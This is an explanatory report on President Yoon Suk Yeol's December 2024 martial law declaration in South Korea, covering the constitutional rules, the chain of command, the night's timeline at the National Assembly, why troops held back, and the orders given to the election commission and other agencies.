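# South Korea's December 2024 martial law and the January 2025 standoff over President Yoon's arrest

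## What happened, and who held which powers?

At 22:27 on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared emergency martial law on television. This is the stronger of the two forms of martial law that the country's constitution permits. He sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly, the single-chamber parliament, and the army general he had picked as martial law commander issued a proclamation banning all political activity, including the Assembly's, from 23:00. Members still got into the building, some by climbing the fence, and at 01:02 the next morning they voted 190 to 0 to require Yoon to lift martial law. He did so at about 04:30, after a cabinet meeting.

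The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended his powers but left him in office until the Constitutional Court could rule. Police, prosecutors and the Corruption Investigation Office (CIO), an independent agency that investigates crimes by high officials, were by then investigating the affair, and the CIO obtained a court warrant for his arrest on 31 December. On 3 January 2025, the Presidential Security Service (PSS), which guards the president, kept the investigators from reaching him. They returned on 15 January and took him into custody after the guards stood aside. On 4 April, the Constitutional Court's eight justices unanimously removed him from office, as Gong (2025) reported in *South Korea's president removed from office over ill-fated declaration of martial law*. Lee Jae-myung, the opposition leader, won the election that followed on 3 June.

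In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection. He appealed, prosecutors asked for the death penalty instead, and the High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). As Kim Tong-hyung of the Associated Press reported in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026), a smaller case ended on 9 July 2026, when the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison term for bypassing his own ministers before the declaration, falsifying a document to conceal this, and using his guards to resist arrest.

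### The law on martial law

Article 77 of the constitution gave Yoon the power to declare martial law. It allows the president to do so "in time of war, armed conflict or similar national emergency" if he needs troops to meet a military necessity or keep public order (Korea Legislation Research Institute [KLRI], *Constitution of the Republic of Korea*, 1987). Precautionary martial law, the weaker form, is for disorder that the civil authorities cannot contain. Emergency martial law, which KLRI translates as "extraordinary", is the stronger form. The Martial Law Act allows it only when there is an enemy in the field or when disturbances "considerably impede" the work of the administration and the courts (Umeda, *FALQs*, Law Library of Congress, 2024).

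Under emergency martial law, the government may take special measures affecting warrants, speech, the press, assembly and association, and the powers of the executive and the judiciary. The list does not include the legislature. Yet the first article of *Martial law proclamation by the Martial Law Commander, Army General Park An-Soo* (Park, 2024, English version) prohibited all political activities, "including those of the National Assembly".

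Before declaring martial law, the president must bring the matter to the State Council, the cabinet he chairs. Its members must deliberate but have no veto. Article 82 of the constitution also requires the prime minister and the ministers concerned to countersign the president's official acts, including military ones. On 3 December the meeting began at 22:17 and lasted five minutes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *That Night President's 'Notification'... Martial Law Cabinet Meeting Without Minutes*. A week later, Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told the Assembly that he had neither seen nor signed a declaration document.

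Once martial law is in force, the president must notify the Assembly without delay, and if a majority of all its members asks him to lift it, he "shall comply". Ending martial law therefore takes 151 of 300 votes, however many members are present, whereas ordinary business needs only a majority of those present, provided half the members attend. Anyone who wanted to keep martial law in force had only to stop 150 members from voting. The constitution makes it harder to do this by arresting them. While the Assembly is in session, as it was that night, nobody may detain a member without its consent unless the member is caught committing a crime. In the version of the Martial Law Act published by KLRI (1987), Article 13 also deals with members' freedom from arrest.

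The vote does not end martial law by itself, though. Martial law stays in force until the president lifts it, and the Act requires him to consult the State Council first, which, as The Asia Business Daily pointed out, leaves room to argue about when it actually ends. Article 76 is stricter about the president's emergency decrees, which lose their force at once if the Assembly withholds approval. On 4 December, three and a half hours passed between the vote and the end of martial law. ICONnect, the blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law, times Yoon's second broadcast at 04:27 and the State Council's resolution at 04:30. *Testing Democratic Resilience*, by the Seoul law professor Won (2025), recalls that in 1952 the president ignored the Assembly's resolution altogether.

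A sitting president can be charged only with insurrection or treason, so investigators had to build their case on insurrection to charge Yoon before he left office. Impeaching a president takes 200 votes, two thirds of the Assembly, and six Constitutional Court justices must then agree to remove him. The first attempt to impeach Yoon, on 7 December, failed because most of his party stayed away. A week later the motion passed by 204 to 85, with 12 votes from his own party, according to CSIS's *The Next Critical Step in South Korea's Impeachment*.

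### Who answered to whom

The constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of the armed forces and also guarantees their political neutrality. The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, ranked below President Yoon in the chain of command. He was a friend from Yoon's school days and had run the Presidential Security Service (PSS) until September 2024. Yoon later said he had discussed martial law only with Kim before telling the cabinet.

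That night's orders went mainly to three military commands. The Special Warfare Command, which controls the special forces, sent troops to the Assembly by helicopter and road. The Capital Defense Command guards Seoul and controls its restricted airspace, so helicopters bound for the Assembly needed its clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence Command, the military's security agency, received orders to find and arrest people on a list and to take part in the raid on the National Election Commission, which runs elections.

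A martial law commander takes over administrative and legal affairs in the area concerned. He normally works under the defence minister, but reports directly to the president when martial law covers the whole country, according to The Korea Times (2024). Because this proclamation was nationwide, the commander, army chief of staff Park An-su, formally answered directly to Yoon. In practice, Yoon did not keep to this or any other chain of command. The Constitutional Court (2025), in *SPECIAL NOTE*, a translation of its verdict, found that he gave instructions to the special warfare commander himself, telephoned the national police chief six times, and called the deputy head of the intelligence service to ask for help for the counterintelligence command. Orders could therefore come from the minister, the martial law commander or Yoon himself.

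The police are a civilian force under the interior ministry, led by a commissioner general. The PSS is separate from both the police and the army and reports to the president. On 11 December its officers refused to let police search the presidential office, according to ABC News' *South Korea's Yoon defends martial law as an act of governance*. The CIO is outside the president's chain of command, which made it a natural agency to investigate him, but its authority to do so was disputed. Won describes a power struggle between the police, the prosecutors and the CIO over jurisdiction. When the CIO went to execute a court's warrant against Yoon in January, it faced the PSS, whose job was to protect him.

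Besides Yoon, a dozen people recur in the events and the trials.

| Person | Post on 3 December 2024 | Part in events |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defence minister | Passed Yoon's orders to the commanders |
| Park An-su | Army chief of staff | Martial law commander; issued the proclamation |
| Kwak Jong-geun | Head of the Special Warfare Command | Commanded the special forces at the Assembly |
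| Lee Jin-woo | Head of the Capital Defense Command | Also had troops at the Assembly |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command | Received the arrest list from Kim |
| Cho Ji-ho | Commissioner general of police | Ordered the police blockade of the Assembly |
| Hong Jang-won | First deputy director, National Intelligence Service | Took Yoon's call about helping Yeo's command |
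| Han Duck-soo | Prime minister | Acting president from 14 December until his own impeachment on 27 December |
| Choi Sang-mok | Finance minister | Acting president during both arrest attempts |
| Woo Won-shik | Speaker of the National Assembly | Climbed a fence to get in; presided over the vote |
| Lee Jae-myung | Leader of the Democratic Party | Called citizens to the Assembly; president since June 2025 |
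| Park Chong-jun | Head of the PSS | In charge of the guards on 3 January |

### Yoon's quarrel with the Assembly

Yoon, a conservative and former prosecutor general, narrowly beat Lee Jae-myung for the presidency in 2022. He never had a majority in parliament. His People Power Party lost heavily in the April 2024 election, which left the liberal Democratic Party with 170 of the 300 seats, according to Asia News Network's *Constitutional Court dismisses impeachment of South Korean PM Han Duck-soo* (2025). With its smaller allies, the opposition had 192 seats. That was enough to pass bills but not to override a veto if every member voted, since an override takes two thirds of those present. The Assembly passed bills and Yoon vetoed them, which left the two sides deadlocked.

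The opposition could impeach officials and cut the budget without the president's signature. Impeaching an official below the president took a simple majority of all Assembly members, and because impeachment suspends the official at once, it could leave a post empty for months before any court considered the merits. The Assembly needs the government's consent to raise an item of spending, but not to lower one. In late 2024 its budget committee approved a 2025 budget that only made cuts, which according to the Constitutional Court had never happened before. The Korea Times' *South Korea President Yoon Suk Yeol declares emergency martial law* (2024) reported that the Democratic Party also filed impeachment motions against the state auditor and the chief prosecutor just before the declaration.

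In his speech declaring martial law, Yoon complained of 22 impeachment motions since he took office, slashed budgets for public safety, and a "legislative dictatorship", in the translation given by Anna J. Park (2024) in *South Korean president declares martial law*. He also gave a broader justification, saying he was acting against the threat from North Korea's communists and to eradicate "anti-state forces" at home, by which he plainly meant the opposition. The leader of his own party, Han Dong-hoon, called the declaration illegal and promised to help overturn it.

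Nine days later Yoon gave a longer defence. He now said that martial law had been a warning to the opposition and an "act of governance" that no investigator could examine, and that the nearly 300 soldiers at the Assembly were there to keep order. He claimed he had sent troops to the election commission because North Korea had hacked it, a claim that cast doubt on his party's defeat in April, as Reuters (2024) noted. The commission is a constitutional body with judges among its members, so he considered a search under warrant "virtually impossible" and had told the defence minister to inspect its computers instead, according to the passage carried in Daum's *Foreign spies and compromised election system*. The argument is odd because he justified sending soldiers without a judge's permission by saying that permission was hard to get.

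The 22 impeachment motions Yoon cited were real, and the Constitutional Court wrote that they raised concerns about the use of impeachment as a tool of political pressure. It also wrote that the blame for the deadlock did not lie with one party. The court then considered whether there was an emergency on 3 December. On that date, only two of the impeachment cases were still pending, the bills Yoon objected to had not taken effect, and the full Assembly had yet to vote on the new budget, with the old one still in effect. The court also noted that the election commission had dealt with most of its security weaknesses before the April vote.

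On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court sentenced Yoon to 23 years, down from 30 at first instance, over drone flights into North Korea that were meant to provoke Pyongyang and create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). A year earlier, a special counsel, an independent prosecutor, had concluded that Yoon wanted to eliminate his opponents and monopolise power, and traced the planning back to October 2023. If the prosecutor's date is right, the planning began before the April election and more than a year before the budget fight.

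### Why the words frightened people

South Korean governments declared martial law some 16 times after 1948, according to a count that Umeda cites, all before the democratic constitution of 1987. The last period before 2024 began in October 1979, after the assassination of the dictator Park Chung-hee. General Chun Doo-hwan took control of the army that December, and on 17 May 1980 the cabinet approved extending martial law to the whole country. People protested in the south-western city of Gwangju. Paratroopers beat and shot them, residents took up arms and drove the soldiers out, and the army then retook the city by force. The paratroopers belonged to the Special Warfare Command, which also sent troops to the National Assembly by helicopter in 2024.

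Anyone over fifty could remember this, and politicians had it in mind too when rumours of a new martial law plan spread in Seoul in the months before December. Most people thought the rumours absurd. Chun In-bum, a retired general, dismissed them as conspiracy theory in a September newspaper column, as the historian Delury recounts in *Martial Law in South Korea*. Chun added that if he was wrong, democracy would depend on how alert the citizens were and how passive the army was.

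## Why did the troops fail to stop the National Assembly's vote?

The soldiers could have kept martial law in force by removing just 40 of the 190 members who voted to end it, which would have left 150, one short of the majority the constitution requires. They removed nobody. They reached the Assembly well over an hour after the declaration, took most of another hour to get into the main building, and were still outside the plenary hall when the members voted.

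Officers who refused orders or stalled delayed the operation somewhat, and poor planning probably delayed it more. Every general ordered to send troops to the Assembly did so.

Many of these times differ by a few minutes between accounts. The times of Yoon's calls come from Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the Special Warfare Command, who answered the calls.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17:00 | Special forces units receive orders to prepare for an operation |
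| 22:27 | Yoon declares emergency martial law |
| 22:48 | The special forces ask to fly into Seoul's restricted airspace; the Capital Defense Command refuses |
| 23:04 | Police have blocked every entrance to the Assembly |
| 23:25 | The martial law commander issues the proclamation, with effect from 23:00 |
| 23:31 | The helicopters get clearance |
| 23:36 | Yoon calls Kwak for the first time |
| About 23:50 | The helicopters reach the Assembly |
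| 00:31 | Yoon calls Kwak for the second time |
| 00:36 | Soldiers have broken a window and entered the main building |
| 00:48 | The session opens |
| 00:50–01:00 | Kwak passes the order to remove members to a brigade commander |
| 01:02 | The Assembly votes 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 01:11 | Soldiers begin to withdraw |
| 04:27 | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law |
| 04:30 | The cabinet approves |

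### The cordon and the helicopters

The police reached the National Assembly before the troops. Yoon and the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had met the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, and the Seoul police chief, Kim Bong-sik, at about 19:00, and the two chiefs had riot units ready before the declaration. The court that convicted Yoon in February 2026 found that the police restricted entry, loosened the cordon for a while and then closed it completely, according to a summary of the judgment in The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason" Yoon Suk Yeol Sentenced to Life*. Senior police officers testified that the two chiefs ordered the full closure, according to the same newspaper's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*. Cho gave the order after the martial law commander had told him the proclamation's contents and Yoon had telephoned him repeatedly.

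Some members got past the police cordon by climbing the fence. Mok Hyun-tae, who headed the police guard at the Assembly, kept turning members away but quietly let others through, which the court counted in his favour when it sentenced him. The leader of a small conservative party, who argued with officers at the gate, said afterwards that some officers did not seem to know what to do.

Yoon's party may have kept more members away from the vote than the police did. Its floor leader called them to party headquarters instead of the Assembly, and 90 of the 108 missed the vote, compared with 20 of the 192 opposition members. The absences did not help Yoon, because the 172 opposition members who got in were enough to pass the motion.

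The special forces, meanwhile, were delayed waiting for permission to fly. At 22:48, or 22:46 by another account, they asked the Capital Defense Command to let their helicopters into the restricted airspace over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had to approve the request, asked the purpose of the flight. He got no clear answer and refused three times (Won 2025, *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*). Clearance came at 23:31. From then until 01:18, 24 flights carried 240 soldiers to the Assembly, and some arrived after the vote.

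If the colonel had said yes at once instead of 43 minutes later, and everything else had taken as long as it did, soldiers would have broken into the main building at about 23:53, nearly an hour before the session opened. Fewer members would probably have been inside. Their aides started piling up furniture when they saw the helicopters coming, so they would have had the same amount of time to build barricades, but with fewer people to help.

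The colonel's job was to keep unexplained aircraft out of the capital's airspace, and he needed no opinion about martial law to apply that ordinary rule to the night's extraordinary flight. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* calls his refusals "disciplined disobedience", though "disobedience" may be the wrong word. Won counts him among the night's hidden heroes. The colonel's own superior, Lee Jin-woo, head of the Capital Defense Command, was sending troops to the Assembly that same night.

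### Inside the building

The soldiers who broke in belonged to the 707th Special Mission Group, an elite unit of the Special Warfare Command. Its commander, Colonel Kim Hyun-tae, had 97 people at the Assembly, including himself. He told the Constitutional Court that his mission was to "blockade and secure" the main building and the members' offices, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Sixth Impeachment Trial at the Constitutional Court* (2025). He split the first 25 to arrive into two teams, one of which guarded the back gate. He had planned to enter the main building through the front entrance, but the crowd there was so large that he decided, without an order from Kwak, to break a window. He said he never intended to enter the plenary hall.

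Inside, staff sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers and blocked the entrances to the hall with furniture. They also stopped other soldiers who tried to get in from the fourth floor. Nobody fired a shot. Won writes that nobody was hurt, although other accounts report injuries in the scuffles.

It is uncertain when the 151st member arrived, giving the Assembly the majority it needed to end martial law. Kwak says Yoon was watching the news channel YTN at 00:31 and thought there were too few members for a vote. Kim Hyun-tae says Kwak rang him at 00:36 to ask whether the soldiers could go in, since there must not be more than 150 members. If Yoon and Kwak had the numbers right, the majority formed between 00:36 and 01:02, when the soldiers were already in the building. But neither man was there to count. The opening of the session at 00:48 does not show when the majority formed either,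 because the Assembly can open with far fewer members.

### The order to remove the members

Kwak has given much the same account in parliament, at the Constitutional Court and at Yoon's criminal trial. He said Yoon called him twice on a secure phone, and in the second call told him to break down the door if necessary, go in and drag everyone out. The Asia Business Daily's *Kwak Jonggeun Testifies in Yoon's Insurrection Trial* reported that he remembered the order clearly because of Yoon's remark about the television. The Constitutional Court believed him, finding in *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* that Yoon had told Kwak and others that the quorum seemed not to have been met and that they should "drag out all the people in there".

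Yoon denied ordering the arrest of lawmakers when he first appeared before the Constitutional Court in January 2025, according to JURIST's *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers* (2025). His lawyer Seok Dong-hyun had already told reporters that Yoon never used the words "arrest them" or "drag them out", and his legal team argued that a legal expert would not talk like that, The Korea Times reported. Two weeks after his first appearance, Yoon added that he had known it was impossible to drag members out, because hundreds of civilians were in the building and the troops had already been told to withdraw after the vote.

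The former defence minister said he had told commanders to get the *yowon*, meaning the troops, out, and that they had misheard this as *euiwon*, members of the Assembly. Kwak replied that no troops were in the building when he took the call, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders, ex-spy agency official testify against president*.

The timing favours Kwak's account. If Yoon's second call came at 00:31, the soldiers had not yet entered or were only just entering, so the minister's version of the order would have had nobody to apply to. The vote was also still half an hour away, which is too early for Yoon's point about the withdrawal to hold. Both replies to Kwak therefore require him to have misremembered the time of the call as well as the words.

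Kwak did have a motive to blame Yoon, because he was facing charges over that night and attributing the order to the president made him look like a subordinate under pressure rather than a planner. In his first public account, on 6 December, he named only the defence minister as the source of the order. Four days later, he said Yoon had called him personally. Lee Jin-woo and Yeo In-hyung, the head of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, were also accused, and both declined to answer some of the most important questions at the Constitutional Court. Lee admitted that Yoon had phoned him but would not say what the call was about. He had reportedly told investigators earlier that Yoon wanted members removed by "firing guns and breaking down doors" if necessary.

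Testimony from Kwak's subordinates is more useful because it covers what he said before he had any blame to shift. Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun commanded the 1st Special Forces Brigade, which sent two battalions, about 250 soldiers. He told a parliamentary committee that Kwak called him between 00:50 and 01:00 and said the president had ordered them to break down the door and drag out the members, and to cut the electricity if necessary. Lee repeated the order back and asked whether it had really come from the president. Kwak hesitated slightly, said yes and hung up. The commander of Lee's 1st Battalion then called, and Lee told him the same thing in a conversation that he later learned was recorded. A staff officer in the room heard Lee's side of the conversation with Kwak, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*.

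All this is good evidence that Kwak attributed the order to Yoon before the vote, but it cannot establish Yoon's exact words, and accounts differ on the details. In the defence minister's indictment, prosecutors alleged that Yoon told Kwak to use an axe, but Kwak says Yoon did not. Kwak also says that cutting the power was his own idea, because the Assembly votes electronically, but Lee Sang-hyun remembers it as part of what Kwak passed on from the president.

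Kim Hyun-tae's testimony only partly supports this account. He said there was no order to pull members out, and that it would not have been allowed in any case. But he also said that at 00:36 Kwak asked him, in a gentle and almost pleading tone, whether he could get in, because the number must not exceed 150. It is hard to think of a reason for that request other than stopping the vote.

### What the officers did with it

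Kwak's conduct is hard to judge. He said on 6 December that he had forbidden commanders to give live ammunition to individual soldiers, that dragging members out was "clearly an illegal act", and that he had ordered his troops not to enter the plenary hall. But at 00:17 on the night of the vote, about 15 minutes before Yoon's second call, he was asking Kim Hyun-tae about using tasers or blank rounds. He then asked about getting into the hall, raised the idea of cutting the power, and finally passed the president's order to a brigade commander minutes before the vote. The defence minister kept phoning to hurry him, more than ten times according to Kwak's account to prosecutors, The Korea Times reported. Kwak seems to have pressed his subordinates without insisting on a result, perhaps hoping that one of them would tell him it could not be done.

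Kim Hyun-tae told Kwak that the rules did not allow tasers or blanks. When Kwak asked about entering the hall, Kim replied, by Kwak's account, that they should not force their way in.

Lee Sang-hyun obeyed and gave the order to his battalion commander, but almost at once he felt uncomfortable. He thought that this could become a political issue and told his soldiers to come out of the building. He had already kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians, according to The Diplomat.

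Two other officers received orders to bring out members and did not carry them out. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command told his troops to wait before crossing the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the island where the Assembly stands. Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who also had orders to disperse the crowd, did as little as possible, according to Won. Kim later testified that a soldier has to obey his superiors only when the mission is to defend the country and its people. Many ordinary soldiers said they had been reluctant and had deliberately worked slowly.

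### Yoon's account of a token force

Yoon's broader defence is that he sent too few soldiers to do what he is accused of. In his closing statement at the impeachment trial, published in machine translation by Lee Jon-young in *I apologize and thank the people...84 days after martial law*, he described the declaration as a public appeal in the form of martial law. He said he sent 280 soldiers, of whom 106 entered the grounds and 15 the main building before the vote. He said he had asked the defence minister for a small number of experienced, unarmed soldiers because he expected the Assembly to demand an end to martial law quickly. He also argued that if he had wanted a dictatorship, he would not have chosen a weekday or waited until after the announcement to move his troops.

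The trial court accepted that Yoon had ordered the troops not to carry live ammunition, in order to limit the use of force. Kwak and Lee Sang-hyun also say they kept ammunition from the soldiers, and Lee Sang-hyun confirmed that Kwak gave such an order. These claims are compatible, but together they make it harder to treat the missing ammunition as proof that officers were defying Yoon. The court's finding is also difficult to reconcile with the remark about firing guns that Lee Jin-woo reportedly described to investigators.

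The soldiers carried rifles, though, and according to the broadcaster MBC about 5,000 live rounds went to the Assembly with them. Yoon's troop figures also look low. The 707th and the two battalions of the 1st Brigade add up to nearly 350 soldiers, not counting the Capital Defense Command. His figure of 15 soldiers inside the main building would cover only Kim Hyun-tae's team, but Lee Sang-hyun also called soldiers out of the building. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Soldier and the Democratic State* gives a much higher figure of about 1,500 soldiers at the Assembly. That is probably the total for the whole night, since the defence ministry counted 1,580 across all operations.

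A conversation after the vote is the evidence hardest to reconcile with the claim that the force was a token one. Yoon reportedly asked the defence minister, Kim, how many soldiers he had sent to the Assembly. When Kim said about 500, Yoon replied that he had told Kim this was not enough and that Kim should have sent 1,000. The trial court also noted that neither man had planned when to withdraw the troops, which is odd if they expected the Assembly to end martial law within hours.

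Yoon admitted that he could not tell the commanders beforehand that martial law was only an appeal. Kwak says he heard nothing that night either about a warning, keeping order or protecting citizens. So even if Yoon privately meant it as a show, the officers who received his orders could not have known that, and had to decide what to do as if the orders were serious.

### From the vote to half past four

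After the vote, Speaker Woo Won-shik announced that the declaration was void, and at 01:08 he told the soldiers to leave. The defence ministry said martial law would remain in effect until the president ended it. Soldiers began leaving at 01:11, and the Speaker's office said they had all left by 01:18. Yoon has cited the prompt withdrawal as evidence that he respected the result.

Seven soldiers of the 707th were still operating in the building at 01:06, when security cameras recorded them opening a basement switchboard and turning off the main and backup power to part of the building. Half of one basement floor was dark for 5 minutes and 48 seconds. If they had cut the right circuit twenty minutes earlier, they might have disrupted an electronic vote. Kwak says he only asked about cutting the power.

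The martial law commander, Park An-su, recalled the next day that Yoon had gone to the martial law command post, inside the Joint Chiefs of Staff's headquarters, a little after 01:00. The Korea Times reported at the time that the visit was meant to encourage the staff there. Yoon reportedly complained during the visit about the number of troops, and he also looked for a copy of the National Assembly Act. No one at the meeting discussed lifting martial law.

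Prosecutors say that Yoon told Lee Jin-woo to keep going, saying that nobody had confirmed that 190 members were present and that he could declare martial law two or three more times. Oh Sang-bae, an officer who rode to the Assembly in Lee's car, testified that he had heard Yoon consider a second declaration (Lee Si-jin, 2025, *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*). The trial court found that the defence minister also discussed ways to counter the vote with Roh Sang-won, a former head of the Defense Intelligence Command who had helped him plan the operation.

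Kim Byung-joo, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly, asked Park why he had instructed the Capital Defense Command at 02:00 to check what additional troops it could send. Park said he had never given such an order, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generals Involved in Martial Law Whose Testimonies Contradict Each Other*. If he did, the martial law command was still preparing for a second attempt an hour after the Assembly had voted.

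In those hours, Yoon was required to lift martial law but had not yet done so, which left any officer on duty facing a contradiction. Assembly members did not trust him to comply, so they stayed in session. At 04:27 Yoon said on television that he had withdrawn the troops and would end martial law as soon as enough ministers arrived for a cabinet meeting. The martial law command disbanded at 04:49, and the Assembly adjourned at 05:54, after receiving confirmation from the cabinet.

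### Why the soldiers held back

The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the "passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police. Most of them did act passively, but there are several competing explanations for why, some better supported than others.

Secrecy is the best documented reason the troops failed. The trial court found that the defence minister kept parts of the plan from his own commanders and only hinted at their missions. They guessed what he meant, believed that as soldiers they had to obey, and both hoped and feared that it might never happen. Those below them knew even less. A retired general told The Diplomat that field commanders received broad directives such as "occupy the National Assembly", without rules on the use of force. The soldiers of the 707th had heard that the situation with North Korea was serious, although the North's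 army had not moved. Most of the soldiers did not learn their destination until they were on the way.

The deception helped Yoon at first, because soldiers who believed they were going to deal with North Korea had no reason to refuse to board a helicopter. It worked against him once they landed and faced politicians' aides with fire extinguishers. Their briefing had not prepared them to use force on such people, and one soldier said he felt betrayed by his superiors. If the briefing had been more honest, more soldiers might have refused to board, but those who went might have been more determined.

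Late planning explains at least as much of the failure. The trial court concluded that Yoon decided on 1 December to seize the Assembly, by force if necessary, and thought the measures too crude to have been prepared long in advance. This is hard to reconcile with the special counsel's view that the planning went back to 2023, or with Yoon's conviction over the drone flights into North Korea. Kwak also testified that at a dinner on 1 October 2024, Yoon talked about emergency powers and places to secure. The evidence is consistent if Yoon had wanted martial law for months but nobody worked out how to hold the Assembly building until the last few days.

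The troops had little time to carry out the order to remove the members. Yoon gave it to Kwak at 00:31, and Kwak passed it to Lee Sang-hyun some 20 to 30 minutes later. By the time it reached a battalion commander, the vote was at most twelve minutes away. Even a willing battalion would have had to clear the furniture, get through the staff and carry out 40 members before then, without live ammunition. Hesitation higher in the chain of command used up much of that half hour, so the effects of planning and reluctance are hard to separate.

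The crowd directly affected at least one military decision. Kim Hyun-tae broke a window because there were too many people at the front door. Lee Jae-myung had begun livestreaming to an audience of 70,000 on his way to the Assembly, before the police sealed it, and about 2,000 people gathered outside. When a Democratic Party spokeswoman grabbed a soldier's rifle, he briefly pointed it at her and then walked away, and millions watched the video. The cameras probably made soldiers more careful, although no soldier's testimony establishes how much.

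Doubts about the legality of the orders are the most appealing explanation, but the testimony for it needs the most caution. Nearly all the witnesses explained their motives after the operation had failed, when it was in their interest to have opposed it. Their actions at the time are better evidence and do show restraint, but the reasons they gave were often not legal ones. The colonel who held up the helicopters wanted to know what the flight was for, and Lee Sang-hyun was worried about politics. Of the commanders at the Assembly, Kwak spoke most plainly about illegality, but he had passed the order on himself.

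The memory of the 1980 killings in Gwangju plausibly helped restrain the troops, but there is little evidence that it did. Georgetown Security Studies Review notes that the night reminded many South Koreans of the killings, and the soldiers presumably knew that their command had sent paratroopers there. Several bowed to the crowd in apology as they left, which may reflect that memory, but they could have been apologizing only for breaking into parliament.

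There is even less evidence that a younger generation of soldiers refused to stop the vote. Colonels and generals made the decisions that can be traced to a named person. Kwak was 56 and had joined the army in 1991, after the return to democracy, so he had spent his whole career under a constitution that no president had yet suspended. But so had many officers who obeyed, so this poorly explains why some did not.

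All of these explanations face the objection that the senior commanders mostly did as they were told. Georgetown Security Studies Review argues that the military leadership "readily accepted" Yoon's orders. It quotes Ahn Byung-seok, a former deputy commander of the joint US–South Korean forces, who was pained by the question of why senior officers had not resisted. The objection is largely right, since the special forces took off, the police closed the gates, and soldiers smashed their way into the parliament. Fear may have played a part, as the defence minister had told commanders by video link at 22:30 that he would punish insubordination. Prosecutors also allege that Yeo's command had vetted generals in advance, keeping the commanders who would lead the operation in their posts and excluding officers who opposed martial law, as Financial News (2026) reported from Yoon's appeal. If that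 is true, the senior commanders obeyed partly because they had been chosen as people who would.

So the refusals came late, from people who would have had to physically seize the members or order others to do so in person. Kwak could have refused much earlier. He told the trial court that on 9 November Yoon had said the only way out was "special means", which he understood to mean martial law. More than three weeks later, on the afternoon of 3 December, his units were preparing to fly.

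## What did other agencies do with the orders they received that night?

While the special forces were heading for the Assembly, Yoon, his ministers and the counterintelligence chief, Yeo In-hyung, were also giving orders to other agencies. They wanted the election commission's servers, as well as help with tracking down and arresting politicians and with cutting off power and water to news organisations critical of the government. Soldiers entered the commission but left the servers behind. The arrest teams caught nobody, and the news organisations kept their power and water.

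Few of the people who received these orders openly refused them. Several say they did nothing, and others passed the orders on in weaker terms. The Assembly's vote cut the operation short, so nobody knows how long they would have gone without fully complying.

| Order | Who gave it | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the election commission | Yoon, through the defence minister | Defense Intelligence Command | Obeyed |
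| Copy and secure its servers | Yeo | Counterintelligence officers | Military lawyers objected; investigators waited nearby |
| Arrest 14 people | Defence minister | Yeo | Sent out teams, which arrested nobody |
| Help Yeo's command | Yoon | Hong Jang-won, intelligence service | Did nothing, by his account |
| Track the people on the list | Yeo | Cho Ji-ho, police | Refused, by his lawyer's account |
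| Arrest members of the Assembly | Yoon | Cho Ji-ho, police | Ignored it, by his lawyer's account |
| Cut power and water to the media | Yoon, through the interior minister | Heo Seok-gon, fire service | Passed it on in vaguer terms |

### The election commission's servers

The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, later told reporters that the troops at the commission were there to "secure evidence of election fraud" and confirmed that Yoon wanted this, The Korea Times reported. The court that sentenced Yoon to life in prison found that Yoon and Kim had agreed to seize and analyse the commission's servers and interrogate its staff, according to The Asia Business Daily.

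The first soldiers to reach the commission's headquarters in Gwacheon, just outside Seoul, came from the Defense Intelligence Command, a military spy agency separate from Yeo's Defense Counterintelligence Command. Ten of them entered, armed with pistols, and six went straight to the computer room. Security cameras recorded them there at 22:31, four minutes after Yoon declared martial law, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Opposition Lawmakers on National Assembly's Public Administration Committee Analyze CCTV*. They photographed several servers, including the one that holds the voter list for early voting, and kept making phone calls. To get there that quickly, they must have set out before the declaration.

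The soldiers at the election commission took the phones of the five officials on night duty and let nobody in or out. About 100 more troops arrived at around 00:30 and guarded the lobby (The Korea Times, *Martial law soldiers sent to buildings of election commission, liberal YouTuber*, 2024). In all, 297 soldiers went to the commission's three sites. The commission said they occupied its headquarters for about 3 hours and 20 minutes and removed no internal material (The Asia Business Daily, *The Election Commission*). The Constitutional Court nevertheless ruled that taking the phones and filming the computers amounted to a warrantless search and seizure, which also violated the commission's independence (*SPECIAL NOTE*).

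Yeo's own officers were slower to act. Jeong Seong-woo, who headed the counterintelligence command's first division, told a parliamentary committee that Yeo had verbally ordered him to copy and secure the servers. Jeong asked the command's legal officers whether copying was lawful, whether he could take a whole server if copying was impossible, and whether a court might reject the result as illegally obtained evidence. All seven strongly opposed the plan, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Female Doll Commander Orders Election Commission Server Securing* (the headline mistranslates Yeo's name). Their head, whom Won identifies as Colonel Yoon Bi-na, said that the search would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act, and that investigators had to specify the alleged crime before searching for evidence of it.

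This is one of the night's clearest legal objections, and seven people besides Jeong can confirm it. But Jeong agreed that the conversation was between 01:00 and 02:00, and the Assembly voted at 01:02. The lawyers therefore probably gave their advice when the operation was already collapsing, and their advice cannot be why Yeo's officers had not taken the servers earlier.

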